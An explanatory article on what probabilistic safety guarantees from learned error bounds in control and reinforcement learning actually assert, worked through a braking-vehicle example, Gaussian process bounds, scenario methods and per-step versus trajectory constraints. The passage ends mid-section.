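# What probabilistic safety guarantees from learned error bounds assert

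## How a learned error bound becomes a safety guarantee

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that a system will respect a constraint with at least a given probability, for example that a vehicle has at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping before an obstacle. In control engineering and reinforcement learning (machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible), such statements often concern systems that rely on a learned model. A learned model is a description, fitted to data, of how the system behaves or where the constraint lies. It is nearly always somewhat wrong, so engineers also use the data to compute an error bound, a limit on how far the model can be from the truth, and the guarantee rests on that bound.

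Model predictive control is a typical setting. The controller predicts how the system will behave over a short horizon, computes the best sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints, applies the first input and then repeats the process. In their review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) explain why the laws of physics alone often give poor predictions. The standard equations for a robotic arm omit wear and contact with the surroundings, and contain errors in the arm's masses and moments of inertia. Learning from data can fill these gaps, but the learned model also has errors.

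### Error bounds and constraint tightening

Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that the state or decision x satisfies the constraint, and let ĥ be the learned version of h. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) calls the model pessimistic where h − ĥ is negative and optimistic where it is positive. Where the model is pessimistic, every point it accepts satisfies the real constraint, though the system may be more cautious than necessary. Where it is optimistic, an optimiser that relies on it can return a decision that violates the real constraint.

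An error bound b(x) limits the optimism, so that h(x) − ĥ(x) ≤ b(x). The bound usually holds only with a certain probability, because any method can err when the data happen to be unrepresentative. The probability that the bound does not hold is called the failure probability, δ.

In constraint tightening, the controller plans against a constraint that is stricter than the real one by at least the error bound. It accepts x only if ĥ(x) + b(x) ≤ 0. Whenever the bound holds, h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + b(x), so h(x) ≤ 0 and the real constraint is satisfied.

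*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) brings the idea of a margin from process control into reinforcement learning under the name "backoffs". Large backoffs secure the constraint but reduce performance, while small ones allow higher rewards but may not secure it. The margin needed also depends on the length of the plan. If a model can be wrong by a certain amount at every step, the errors may add up, so the analysis in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a margin larger than the error per step multiplied by the number of steps.

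A safety margin without an error bound is not a guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an early algorithm for reinforcement learning under constraints, includes "a factor of safety" against its own approximations. This factor is an extra cost equal to the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. The precaution is sensible, but it isn't based on an error bound for the learned model, so nobody can say how much of the approximation error it covers.

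### Why agents operate at the boundary

Model error matters little when a system stays far from its limits. If a vehicle plans to stop 20 m before a wall, an error of half a metre in the predicted stopping distance won't cause a collision. However, an agent that maximises reward has a reason to reduce that margin, and if the margin becomes small enough, the same error could cause a collision.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for constrained Markov decision processes in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In these processes, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, each action brings a reward and a cost, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. If every policy that maximises reward alone exceeds the budget, then every policy that earns the most reward within the budget uses all of it.

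The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best permitted policy leaves some of the budget unused, and we blend it with a policy that maximises reward regardless of cost. If we blend them by averaging the share of discounted time each spends on each state and action, the blend's reward and cost are weighted averages of those of the two policies. Giving the reward-maximising policy a small enough weight therefore raises the reward and keeps the cost within the budget. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best permitted one.

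The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions and a limit on expected cost, so it does not carry over directly to a rule such as "never touch the wall". It also requires that reward and safety conflict. Fan and colleagues note that a policy whose expected cost is below the limit is not always giving up reward. Their local result applies where a change that raises the cost also raises the reward, such as going faster, which lengthens the stopping distance.

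At the boundary, whether a system is safe depends on the direction of the model error, and optimisation tends to select errors in the unsafe direction. For example, a planner might estimate the cost of many options and keep those whose estimated cost is within the budget. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the options it keeps are disproportionately those whose cost was underestimated. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) treats this as an instance of the "optimizer's curse", a term from Smith and Winkler (2006), and recommends a margin proportional to the uncertainty of the estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds a second mechanism, in which aggressive optimisation moves the system away from the region where the data made the estimates reliable, and the optimiser can then exploit the larger errors there.

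Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. When an agent has exceeded its budget, common algorithms search for the action with the lowest estimated future cost. If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate is 9 in three cases out of four and 11 in the fourth. Its average is 9.5, although neither estimate is biased by itself. Gao and colleagues compared the learned cost estimates of two established algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. High-cost states then look safe, and the agent enters them for the reward.

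Different kinds of error can affect a planner differently. In a small simulation in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to steer to a goal around a forbidden disk. With noisy measurements of the distance to the constraints, it became too cautious and stalled before the goal. With exact distances but a motion model that had the speed wrong by 80 per cent, it planned a safe arc around the disk, but the executed path cut through it, with violations recorded in three of five runs. The test is too small to show much about how often this happens, but it shows that a plan can satisfy every constraint according to the planner's model and still fail in execution.

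### A vehicle, a wall and 25 measurements

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A vehicle is heading toward a wall a distance D away. Full braking slows it at a constant rate θ, its braking strength, which nobody knows exactly. From an entry speed v, it stops after a distance of v²/(2θ). The reward is the entry speed, so the best choice is the fastest speed from which the vehicle can still stop in time, √(2Dθ).

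Saligrama works in symbols, but for a numerical example, suppose the wall is 50 m away and the true braking strength θ is 6 m/s². The fastest safe entry speed is then √600, or 24.5 m/s (about 88 km/h). The controller is not given θ, but it has n = 25 measurements of deceleration from earlier safe stops, each equal to θ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 1 m/s². Their average, θ̂, is the learned model, and its standard error is σ/√n, or 0.2 m/s².

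The simplest controller treats the estimate as the true value and enters at a speed of √(2Dθ̂), which control engineers call certainty equivalence. Its stopping distance is 2Dθ̂/(2θ) = Dθ̂/θ, so the vehicle hits the wall exactly when θ̂ is larger than θ. Normal noise is symmetric, so the average of the measurements is too high as often as it is too low, and the probability of hitting the wall is 1/2.

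This holds for every n. With 2,500 measurements in place of 25, the estimate is ten times as precise, and it is still too high half of the time. (Saligrama also clips the estimate to a range of plausible values known in advance. As long as the true value lies strictly inside the range, clipping cannot move the estimate from one side of it to the other.) More data shrink the overshoot and leave its probability as it was:

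| Number of measurements | Standard error of the estimate | Stopping distance if the estimate is one standard error too high | Probability of hitting the wall | Margin for a 5% risk | Entry speed with that margin, if the estimate is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 m/s² | 51.7 m | 1/2 | 0.33 m/s² | 23.8 m/s |
| 100 | 0.10 m/s² | 50.8 m | 1/2 | 0.16 m/s² | 24.2 m/s |
| 2,500 | 0.02 m/s² | 50.2 m | 1/2 | 0.03 m/s² | 24.4 m/s |

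With the smaller overshoot in the last row, the vehicle reaches the wall at about 1.4 m/s, compared with about 4.5 m/s in the first row. That difference would matter to an insurer, but both impacts violate a constraint that forbids any contact.

The value is exactly one half because the noise is symmetric and the controller uses all of the estimated distance. The difficulty is more general. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) considers decisions that are optimal for a sample of data, and relates the optimizer's curse to the probability that the true outcome is worse than the sample estimate. That probability does not vanish as the sample grows.

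The controller can make a collision less likely by subtracting a margin m from its estimate and entering at √(2D(θ̂ − m)). The vehicle then hits the wall only if the estimate is too high by more than m, which has probability 1 − Φ(√n·m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep this probability at or below δ, the margin must be at least σz/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 5 per cent, z is 1.645, and the smallest such margin is 1.645 × 0.2, or 0.33 m/s². If the estimate is 6 m/s², the vehicle enters at √(100 × 5.67), about 23.8 m/s.

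In this case, the margin lowers the speed by 0.7 m/s and the risk from one half to one in twenty. Half the margin would leave a risk of about one in five. A risk of one in a thousand requires a margin of 0.62 m/s² and an entry speed of 23.2 m/s. Strict safety levels require fairly small reductions in speed here because the noise is assumed to follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails.

### From "the bound holds" to "the system is safe"

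The formula for the violation probability in the braking example is exact, and few real systems allow such a calculation. Most published guarantees use an argument that needs much less. Applied to the vehicle, it has four steps:

1. The 25 measurements yield an estimate θ̂ and a margin m. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true braking strength θ is no smaller than θ̂ − m. This is the error bound.
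2. Suppose that the bound holds. The vehicle enters at √(2D(θ̂ − m)) and needs a distance of D(θ̂ − m)/θ to stop. This is at most D, so it stops before the wall.
3. Every data set for which the bound holds is therefore a data set for which the vehicle is safe. There may be further data sets for which it is safe although the bound fails.
4. An event cannot be less probable than another event that it contains. Hence P(safe) ≥ P(bound holds) ≥ 1 − δ.

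Only step 1 uses statistics, and only step 2 uses the physics of braking. This separation makes the method attractive because a statistician can improve the bound without knowing anything about vehicles, and a control engineer can take the bound as given and reason about the worst case it allows. Saligrama's guarantee for a vehicle that keeps learning over many episodes has the same structure. If the error bound holds after every episode, each episode is safe, so the probability of any violation is at most the probability that the bound fails after at least one episode. Both steps depend on premises. If the road is wet on the day and θ has changed since the vehicle measured it, step 1 bounds the wrong quantity and the conclusion no longer follows.

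The conclusion is a lower limit on the probability of safety, not an estimate of how often accidents happen. For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with its own data and a δ of 5 per cent, the argument limits the average to 50 collisions. The actual average may be 50, 3 or zero, and the four steps do not determine which.

One reason for the gap is that a failed bound need not cause a violation. Many error bounds are two-sided, meaning they limit how far the estimate can be from the truth in either direction. A two-sided 95 per cent bound for the vehicle is θ̂ ± 0.39 m/s², and a controller that subtracts 0.39 can claim safety with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But in half of the cases where this bound fails, the estimate is far too low, so the vehicle enters too slowly and stops early. The true probability of a collision is therefore 2.5 per cent. Even a badly failed bound also does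 no harm if a speed limit holds the vehicle to 20 m/s, because with a braking strength of 6 m/s² it then stops after 33 m regardless of the data. Bound failures and collisions coincide exactly only in the special case above, where the bound is one-sided and the vehicle uses every metre it allows.

The same gap limits what a simulation can confirm. Saligrama simulated 20,000 runs of 5,000 braking episodes each, with a δ of 1 in 25 million, and observed no violation by the controller with the margin. Even if the true risk had been as high as δ, the expected number of violations would have been below 0.001, so the simulation would almost certainly have shown none. Saligrama rightly rests the safety claim on the proof.

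### Error bounds for unknown functions

So far braking strength has been a single number, but more often the unknown is a function. For example, braking strength may depend on road temperature, and the data cover only some temperatures. Gaussian process regression is the most common tool for computing error bounds in this situation.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It has the property that the values of the function at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The user chooses a Gaussian process as a prior, before seeing data, and the data turn it into a posterior. The posterior provides two things at every input x: a mean μ(x), which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ(x), which serves as the measure of uncertainty. (The x in brackets distinguishes it from σ, the noise of the measurements.)

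The main choice in the prior is the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that fixes how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Scampicchio and colleagues note that the usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel, under which values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated and the correlation falls with distance. Suppose the prior for braking strength has a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² at every temperature, the correlation between temperatures 5 degrees apart is 0.61, and the vehicle made all 25 measurements at 10 °C. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.20 m/s² at 10 °C, 0.80 at 15 °C and practically 1 at 30 °C, because measurements at 10 °C give almost no information about braking at 30 °C.

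Error bounds for Gaussian processes usually have the form |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), where f is the true function and β a scaling factor. Such a bound is most useful when it is uniform, meaning that it holds for all x in a set simultaneously, because the controller picks its operating point after receiving the data. The margin now varies with the state, so the controller slows the vehicle down where it lacks data. With β = 2, chosen for illustration, and a prediction of 6 m/s² at every temperature, the vehicle would subtract 0.39 m/s² at 10 °C and enter at 23.7 m/s. At 15 °C it would subtract 1.61 m/s² and enter at 21 m/s, and at 30 °C it would enter at 20 m/s.

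How large β must be depends on how much the true function can vary between the measurements. Many bounds express this through the RKHS norm. A kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the family of functions made up of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. Each function in the family has a norm, a number that grows with the function's size and roughness. Under the temperature kernel above, a function that swings from 1 m/s² above the prior mean to 1 m/s² below it has a norm of at least 1.4 if the swing takes 30 degrees, 2.3 if it takes 5 degrees, and 10 if it takes one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the norm, for kernels of this type, as a generalised energy that penalises rapid oscillation. The standard formulas for β contain the true function's norm or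 an upper limit on it, which Fiedler and colleagues consider very difficult to derive in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues tested how the choice of β affects the safety of SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system, such as the parameters of a robot controller, while trying only settings that are safe according to its error bound. Published implementations have commonly fixed β at 2, 3 or 4 without a proof that the bound then holds. The researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial test function. With β fixed at 2, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With β computed from a proven formula, using the correct norm and a δ of 1 per cent, it tried no unsafe settings in any run, although the guarantee would have allowed for about 100 runs with unsafe settings.

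## What the probability is taken over

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt by running it many times on the same function with new measurement noise, which gave the failure probability a concrete meaning. A real system usually has one data set and one controller, so the meaning of the probability is less obvious. The probability in "with probability at least 1 − δ" can be taken over at least five sources of randomness, and two guarantees with the same δ can allow very different patterns of accidents.

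### Five sources of randomness

A probability is a frequency only if there is something that somebody could repeat. For the braking vehicle, the repetitions would be as follows:

| Source of randomness | What stays fixed | What somebody would have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise in the training data | The vehicle and its braking strength θ | Make 25 new test stops and compute a new estimate and margin |
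| A draw of the true system from a prior | The prior and the method of measurement | Take another vehicle from a population whose braking strengths follow the prior, and measure it |
| Future disturbances | The vehicle, the data and the entry speed | Drive at the wall again under new conditions |
| The calibration sample | The learned model | Collect new cases that played no part in training, and set the margin from them again |
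| The algorithm's own random choices | The vehicle and the data | Run the algorithm again with different random numbers |

In the braking example so far, only the 25 measurements are random. Once the vehicle has made them, the outcome is fixed. If the estimate is 6.4 m/s², subtracting the margin of 0.33 leaves 6.07, which is more than the true value of 6, so the vehicle needs 50.6 m to stop and hits the wall on every attempt. If the estimate is 6.2, it stops in time on every attempt. The 95 per cent is how often the procedure of measuring and subtracting yields a safe speed. To state the chance that one particular speed is safe, the engineer would have to add a prior for θ and make a Bayesian statement.

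A single δ can also cover several sources of randomness. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictive controller that draws a finite number of functions from a Gaussian process posterior and plans inputs that satisfy the constraints for all of them. The guarantee requires at least one of the drawn functions to be within a chosen tolerance of the true function everywhere. Half of δ covers the chance that measurement noise has put the posterior mean too far from the true function, and the other half covers the chance that none of the draws is close enough. If each draw has a one in 1,000 chance of being close enough and δ is 5 per cent, the controller needs about 3,700 draws. No part of δ is needed for disturbances, because the proof assumes that they never exceed a known limit and holds for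 every disturbance within it.

Running this algorithm again on the same data repeats only part of the experiment, because it draws new functions but not new data. The new draws can replace an unlucky set of functions. But if the data are unrepresentative, the true function may be so far from the posterior mean that almost every new set of draws misses it too.

### Guarantees with two levels

Many guarantees contain two probabilities: with probability at least 1 − β over the data, the violation probability is at most ε. (This β plays the role of δ and is unrelated to the scaling factor in Gaussian process bounds.) To see both levels in the braking example, suppose now that the measurements are exact and the recorded decelerations differ because the road surface varies from stop to stop. Each entry speed then has a violation probability, the chance that braking on the next stop is too weak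 for that speed. The vehicle uses the recorded stops to choose its speed, so the violation probability of the chosen speed also depends on them and is itself a random variable, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) points out.

Suppose also that the vehicle enters at the highest speed from which it would have stopped in time on every one of m recorded stops. This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which requires a decision to satisfy a constraint in every one of a finite number of sampled cases, instead of limiting the probability of violating it directly. The chance of hitting the wall on the next stop exceeds ε only if none of the recorded stops was among the weakest fraction ε of all possible stops. If the stops are independent, this has probability (1 − ε)^m, which is just under 0.01 for ε = 0.05 and m = 90. So with a probability of at least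 99 per cent over the draw of the recorded stops, the chance of hitting the wall on the next stop is at most 5 per cent.

The two levels can be combined into one overall limit. At most 1 per cent of data sets lead to a speed with a violation probability above 5 per cent, and in the worst case the vehicle always crashes at those speeds. For the other data sets, the violation probability is at most 5 per cent. Over the recorded stops and the next one together, the probability of a collision is therefore at most

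β + (1 − β)ε = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595.

The actual figure here is lower, at 1/91 or 1.1 per cent, because the vehicle crashes only if the new stop is weaker than all 90 recorded ones, and each of the 91 is equally likely to be the weakest. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a general bound for a class of convex problems. With d decision variables and m recorded cases, r of them discarded, the average violation probability is at most (d + r)/(m + 1).

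The average can look reassuring when the two-level statement does not. With only 25 recorded stops, the overall probability of a collision is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent, so the overall probability that the vehicle stops safely is more than 95 per cent. Yet 0.95^25 is 0.28, so more than a quarter of such data sets lead to a speed at which the vehicle crashes on more than one stop in 20. The average also does not determine the two levels. An overall risk of 5.95 per cent could come from the same risk for every data set, or from certain collision for 5.95 per cent of data sets and no risk for the rest.

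Swapping the two numbers changes the claim, although the overall limit remains 0.0595. Consider a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with its own recorded stops:

- With β = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, an average of at most 10 vehicles have no limit on their risk, and the other 990 each have a risk of at most one in 20 per stop.
- With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, up to 50 vehicles have no limit on their risk, and the other 950 each have a risk of at most one in 100.

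Both versions allow an average of 59.5 collisions on the next stop, but the version with the smaller ε requires 299 recorded stops per vehicle instead of 90. Reversing the order of the levels also changes the claim: "For 95 per cent of future road conditions, at most 1 per cent of data sets lead to a collision." On a day when conditions fall in the remaining 5 per cent, this would allow every vehicle in the fleet to crash.

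Reducing ε takes far more data than reducing β by the same factor. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the number of recorded stops from 90 to 180, whereas reducing ε by the same factor raises it from 90 to about 9,200. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the required number of cases generally grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, whatever the distribution of the uncertainty. A very small β in a published guarantee is therefore easy to achieve, and ε deserves more attention.

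The meaning of β depends on where the cases come from. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) states that β is a probability over the joint distribution of the samples. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes the scenario approach as essentially a randomised algorithm, with β as the risk of drawing a "bad" set. If a computer generates the cases from a known distribution, β covers the algorithm's random choices. An engineer can repeat that draw in seconds, but repeating a draw of recorded stops means going back to the test track.

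Both levels can come from the same physical source. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) learn how a system behaves under random disturbances by running each control many times. They count a control as safe if, at each time up to the end of the run, the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is taken over future disturbances, while a separate confidence level, δ, concerns the past disturbances that shaped the data. In their theorem, δ appears in a condition on the number of runs per control, but the safety claim is stated in terms of 1 − ε alone. The strictest ε in their experiments is 0.1. If δ were 0.01, the combined limit on the risk at any given time would be 0.109.

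### Persistent and recurring failures

In the original example, braking strength is constant and only the measurements are noisy. Suppose 1,000 such vehicles each drive at the wall 100 times, with a margin that allows a 5 per cent risk. If each vehicle estimates θ once and keeps the estimate, the same vehicles, about 50 of them, enter too fast in every episode, and the rest always stop in time.

Now suppose each vehicle discards its old measurements and makes 25 new ones before every episode. Each vehicle then has a separate 5 per cent chance of entering too fast in each episode. The probability of avoiding this in all 100 episodes is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so about 99.4 per cent of the vehicles enter too fast at least once.

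| Number of episodes | Vehicles unsafe at least once, if each keeps its estimate | Vehicles unsafe at least once, if each estimates afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% |

If a mechanic repaired every vehicle after a crash, both fleets would have about 5,000 collisions over the 100 episodes. The failure probability and the average number of collisions are the same in both fleets, but in one the collisions are concentrated in a few vehicles, while in the other nearly every vehicle has some. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes more generally that a probabilistic constraint at one stage does not automatically give a guarantee over indefinitely repeated operation.

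Persistent failures are easier to find. If a vehicle keeps its estimate, one test stop with 60 m of free road shows whether it needs more than 50 m to stop, and the result applies to every later episode. If it makes a new estimate each episode, a successful test gives no information about the error in the next one.

The vehicles in these examples have independent data. If they were instead identical and shared one estimate, all 1,000 would be safe with 95 per cent probability and all 1,000 would crash with 5 per cent probability. The average would still be 50 collisions per episode, but the number in any one episode would be either 0 or 1,000.

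### Model errors along a trajectory

A predictive controller uses its learned model once for each predicted step of a plan. If the model overestimates braking on a cold road, it does so at every step on that road. Yet many prediction methods treat the error at each step as a new random draw.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate the effect with a simple system. Its state x follows x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + θ + w_k, where w_k is noise drawn anew at every step with standard deviation 1, and θ is an unknown constant offset. They compare it with a system whose offset is redrawn from the same distribution at every step. The two systems have identical one-step predictions. Over many steps, a constant offset keeps pushing the state in the same direction, whereas independent offsets partly cancel out. In 20,000 simulated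 trajectories, the spread was significantly smaller with independent offsets.

After N steps, a constant offset θ has moved the state by θ(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95^(N−1)), which approaches 20θ. If the offsets are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the state approaches only 3.2 times that of a single offset. The table below assumes a known starting state and, for illustration, an offset with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the actual risk that the state exceeds its upper limit if the offset is constant but a planner treats it as independent at each step and sets the limit where it calculates a 5 per cent risk.

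| Step | Standard deviation of the state, constant offset | Standard deviation of the state, independent offsets | Actual risk when the planner calculates 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 24% |
| 50 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 35% |

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If the factor were −0.95, the effects of a constant offset would alternate in sign and largely cancel. The offset's contribution to the standard deviation would approach 0.5, compared with 3.2 for independent offsets.

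Hewing and colleagues also consider an error in the factor itself, so the next state is (0.95 + θ)x_k plus noise. A persistent error can then make deviations grow when the model predicts that they shrink. With θ fixed at 0.07, for example, they grow by 2 per cent per step instead of shrinking by 5 per cent. If θ is redrawn at every step, such growth rarely lasts.

Both kinds of error occur in Gaussian process models. The length scale of a kernel is the distance over which function values remain strongly correlated. When it is long compared with the distance the system travels, the model error is nearly constant along the trajectory, and when it is very short, the error behaves like noise drawn independently at each step. A model with a long length scale and one with a short length scale can have the same mean and variance at every state, so the error bars on one-step predictions do not show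 which kind of error applies.

Hewing and colleagues keep the correlations by simulating each trajectory step by step and conditioning the Gaussian process on the values already drawn, so that the same function governs the whole trajectory. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of steps. An approximation that requires less computation linearises the model around its average prediction. It was almost perfect for the constant offset but had significant errors when the factor was uncertain.

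*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) separates model error from process noise and propagates only the noise through the prediction. To compensate, it defines a region where the model is sufficiently certain, meaning that noise makes up most of the variance of a one-step prediction. This relies on the model's average prediction being close to the truth, because model error that contributes little variance at each step can still matter over a long horizon. In the system with the constant offset, an offset with a standard deviation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the one-step variance, but in the long run it contributes a standard deviation of 4 to the state, compared with 3.2 from the noise.

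Robust methods can make the opposite mistake. Prajapat and colleagues point out that most of them propagate uncertainty one step at a time and cannot account for the unknown function staying the same from one step to the next. The predicted region then includes trajectories that no single function could produce, and the controller becomes too cautious. Prajapat and colleagues' controller simulates complete functions and, as the system moves, discards those whose predictions differ too much from the observed motion. This is valid because a function that was wrong at one step cannot become the true one later.

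### Ignoring unlikely functions or allowing for them

Under a Gaussian process, the model error has no upper limit, so any finite margin leaves out some functions. In their survey, Scampicchio and colleagues classify predictive controllers by how they handle this. Methods in one group, described as "oblivious to unlikely model error realizations", assume that the error lies in a bounded set, typically computed from a quantile of the normal distribution, and then apply standard robust control as if the assumption were certain. Scampicchio and colleagues consider this reliable only for predictions one step ahead, because the methods do not calculate the probability that the set contains the whole unknown function.

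"Robust-in-probability" methods construct a region that contains the true function, at all states and inputs simultaneously, with a probability of at least p. They then design a controller that is safe for every function in the region, so the system is safe throughout the run with a probability of at least p. The probability applies to a single event, that the region contains the true function, rather than to each step separately. If the region misses the true function, the guarantee gives no protection at any point in the run. The necessary bounds are also often hard to obtain or too large for practical use.

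Scampicchio and colleagues also describe methods that set the margin from sampled functions, which makes them less conservative. Some come with a proof that the constraints hold over the whole run with the required probability, but the proof assumes that the true system is itself a draw from the identified Gaussian process. Prajapat and colleagues also sample functions, but assume only that the true function is a fixed member of the kernel's RKHS with a known bound on its norm. The probability in a 95 per cent guarantee of this kind is therefore taken over new measurements and new function samples for the same system, while a guarantee that treats the system as a draw from the Gaussian process takes it over new systems.

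## Safety at each step and safety over a whole trajectory

A risk of 1 per cent means little without a period of time. For a controller that acts ten times a second, it may apply to a single step or to an hour's drive of 36,000 steps. A per-step guarantee limits the probability of a violation at each step, while a trajectory guarantee limits the probability of any violation over the whole run. Other versions exist, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations from reinforcement learning alone.

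### Four ways to limit violations

Suppose a run lasts T steps, and the state at each step is either safe or unsafe. Four types of constraint cover most of the guarantees that engineers use:

- An individual chance constraint limits the probability of an unsafe state at each step separately. For every step t, P(state t is unsafe) ≤ ε.
- A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the state is unsafe at one or more steps of the run. P(state 1 or state 2 or … or state T is unsafe) ≤ ε.
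- An expected cumulative cost limit is the constraint in constrained Markov decision processes, where the expected total cost of a run must stay within a budget.
- A limit on the long-run average violation rate applies to the expected share of steps at which the state is unsafe.

Wachi and colleagues describe expected cumulative cost as one of the most popular formulations of safety in reinforcement learning. One reason for its popularity is that the cost has the same form as the reward, so an algorithm can merge the two into a single sum. If the cost is 1 at each unsafe step and 0 at each safe step, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. Dividing its expected value by the number of steps, T, gives the average violation rate.

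The average rate suits systems that can tolerate an occasional violation. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) gives the examples of a building that is sometimes outside its comfort range and a wind turbine whose blades must not come under high stress too often.

A policy can satisfy one of these constraints and fail another. The table below compares five patterns of violations over 100 steps.

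| Pattern of violations | Highest risk at any one step | Probability of at least one violation | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in 100 is unsafe at every step, the rest at none | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Each step is unsafe with a probability of 1%, independently | 1% | 63% | 1 |
| Every run is unsafe at exactly one random step | 1% | 100% | 1 |
| Every run is unsafe at its last step only | 100% | 100% | 1 |
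| One run in 50 is unsafe at exactly one random step | 0.02% | 2% | 0.02 |

All five patterns satisfy a budget of one expected violation per run, equivalent to an average rate of 1 per cent. An individual chance constraint of 1 per cent excludes only the pattern that always has a violation at the last step. A joint chance constraint of 1 per cent allows only the pattern in the first row. It rejects the pattern in the last row, even though that pattern has one-fiftieth as many violations as the first.

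The appropriate constraint depends on the harm. If the first violation destroys the vehicle, later ones don't matter, so the joint constraint fits. If every minute of overheating causes the same small damage, the expected number of violations is the better measure.

Cumulative cost limits often include a discount factor γ below 1, so a cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t. This can hide late violations. With γ = 0.99, a violation with a cost of 1 at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the total, so a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 still meets a discounted budget of 0.01.

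### The range between ε and Tε

Suppose the probability of a violation is exactly ε at each of T steps. The probability of at least one violation is then at least ε, because a violation at the first step is already a violation in the run. For the upper limit, let N be the number of violations. N is at least 1 whenever there is any violation, so the probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected value of N, which is Tε. Hence

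ε ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ Tε.

The probability of a violation during a run equals the lower limit if all violations fall in the same runs, as in the first row of the table, and the upper limit if no run has more than one, as in the third. If ε is only an upper bound on the risk at each step, this probability may be lower than ε.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the probability of any violation can be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, so the upper limit is uninformative. If the steps are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

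Wachi and colleagues note that joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, and that most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation limits the expected number of violations instead. This is safe because the expected number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, but it can be very strict. In the first row of the table, one run in 100 is unsafe throughout. This satisfies a joint limit of 1 per cent, but such runs would have to be 100 times rarer to reduce the expected number of violations to 0.01.

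The longer the run, the smaller the risk allowed at each step. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1 per cent without knowing how violations at different steps are related, the risk per step must be at most 0.01/36,000, or about one in 3.6 million. The limit is almost the same if violations at different steps are independent, because at such small probabilities very few runs have more than one violation. If all violations fell in the same runs, however, a risk of 1 per cent at every step would keep the total risk at 1 per cent.

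Measuring how errors at different steps are related can therefore be useful. In *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, Calafiore (2026) describes the usual practice of setting separate margins for many times and constraints and then adding up their risks. He instead records complete trajectories of prediction errors and builds a "tube" around the planned path, a region that contains nearly all of those trajectories. A trajectory with extreme errors at many steps counts as one exception instead of many.

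The gain from using a tube depends on how the errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the error at each step is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the total risk allowed is 5 per cent. If each step has its own margin, the risk is split into 0.25 per cent per step, and each margin must be 2.8 standard deviations wide. If the error is constant along each trajectory, a tube with a margin of 1.6 standard deviations covers all 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the tube also needs a margin of 2.8 standard deviations and brings almost no benefit.

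### Multiplying one-step bounds

Engineers often prove a bound for a single step and apply it repeatedly. This works only if "safe" means that the system has not violated the constraint and can still avoid doing so. A vehicle 10 m from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but with maximum braking of 6 m/s² it needs 33 m to stop.

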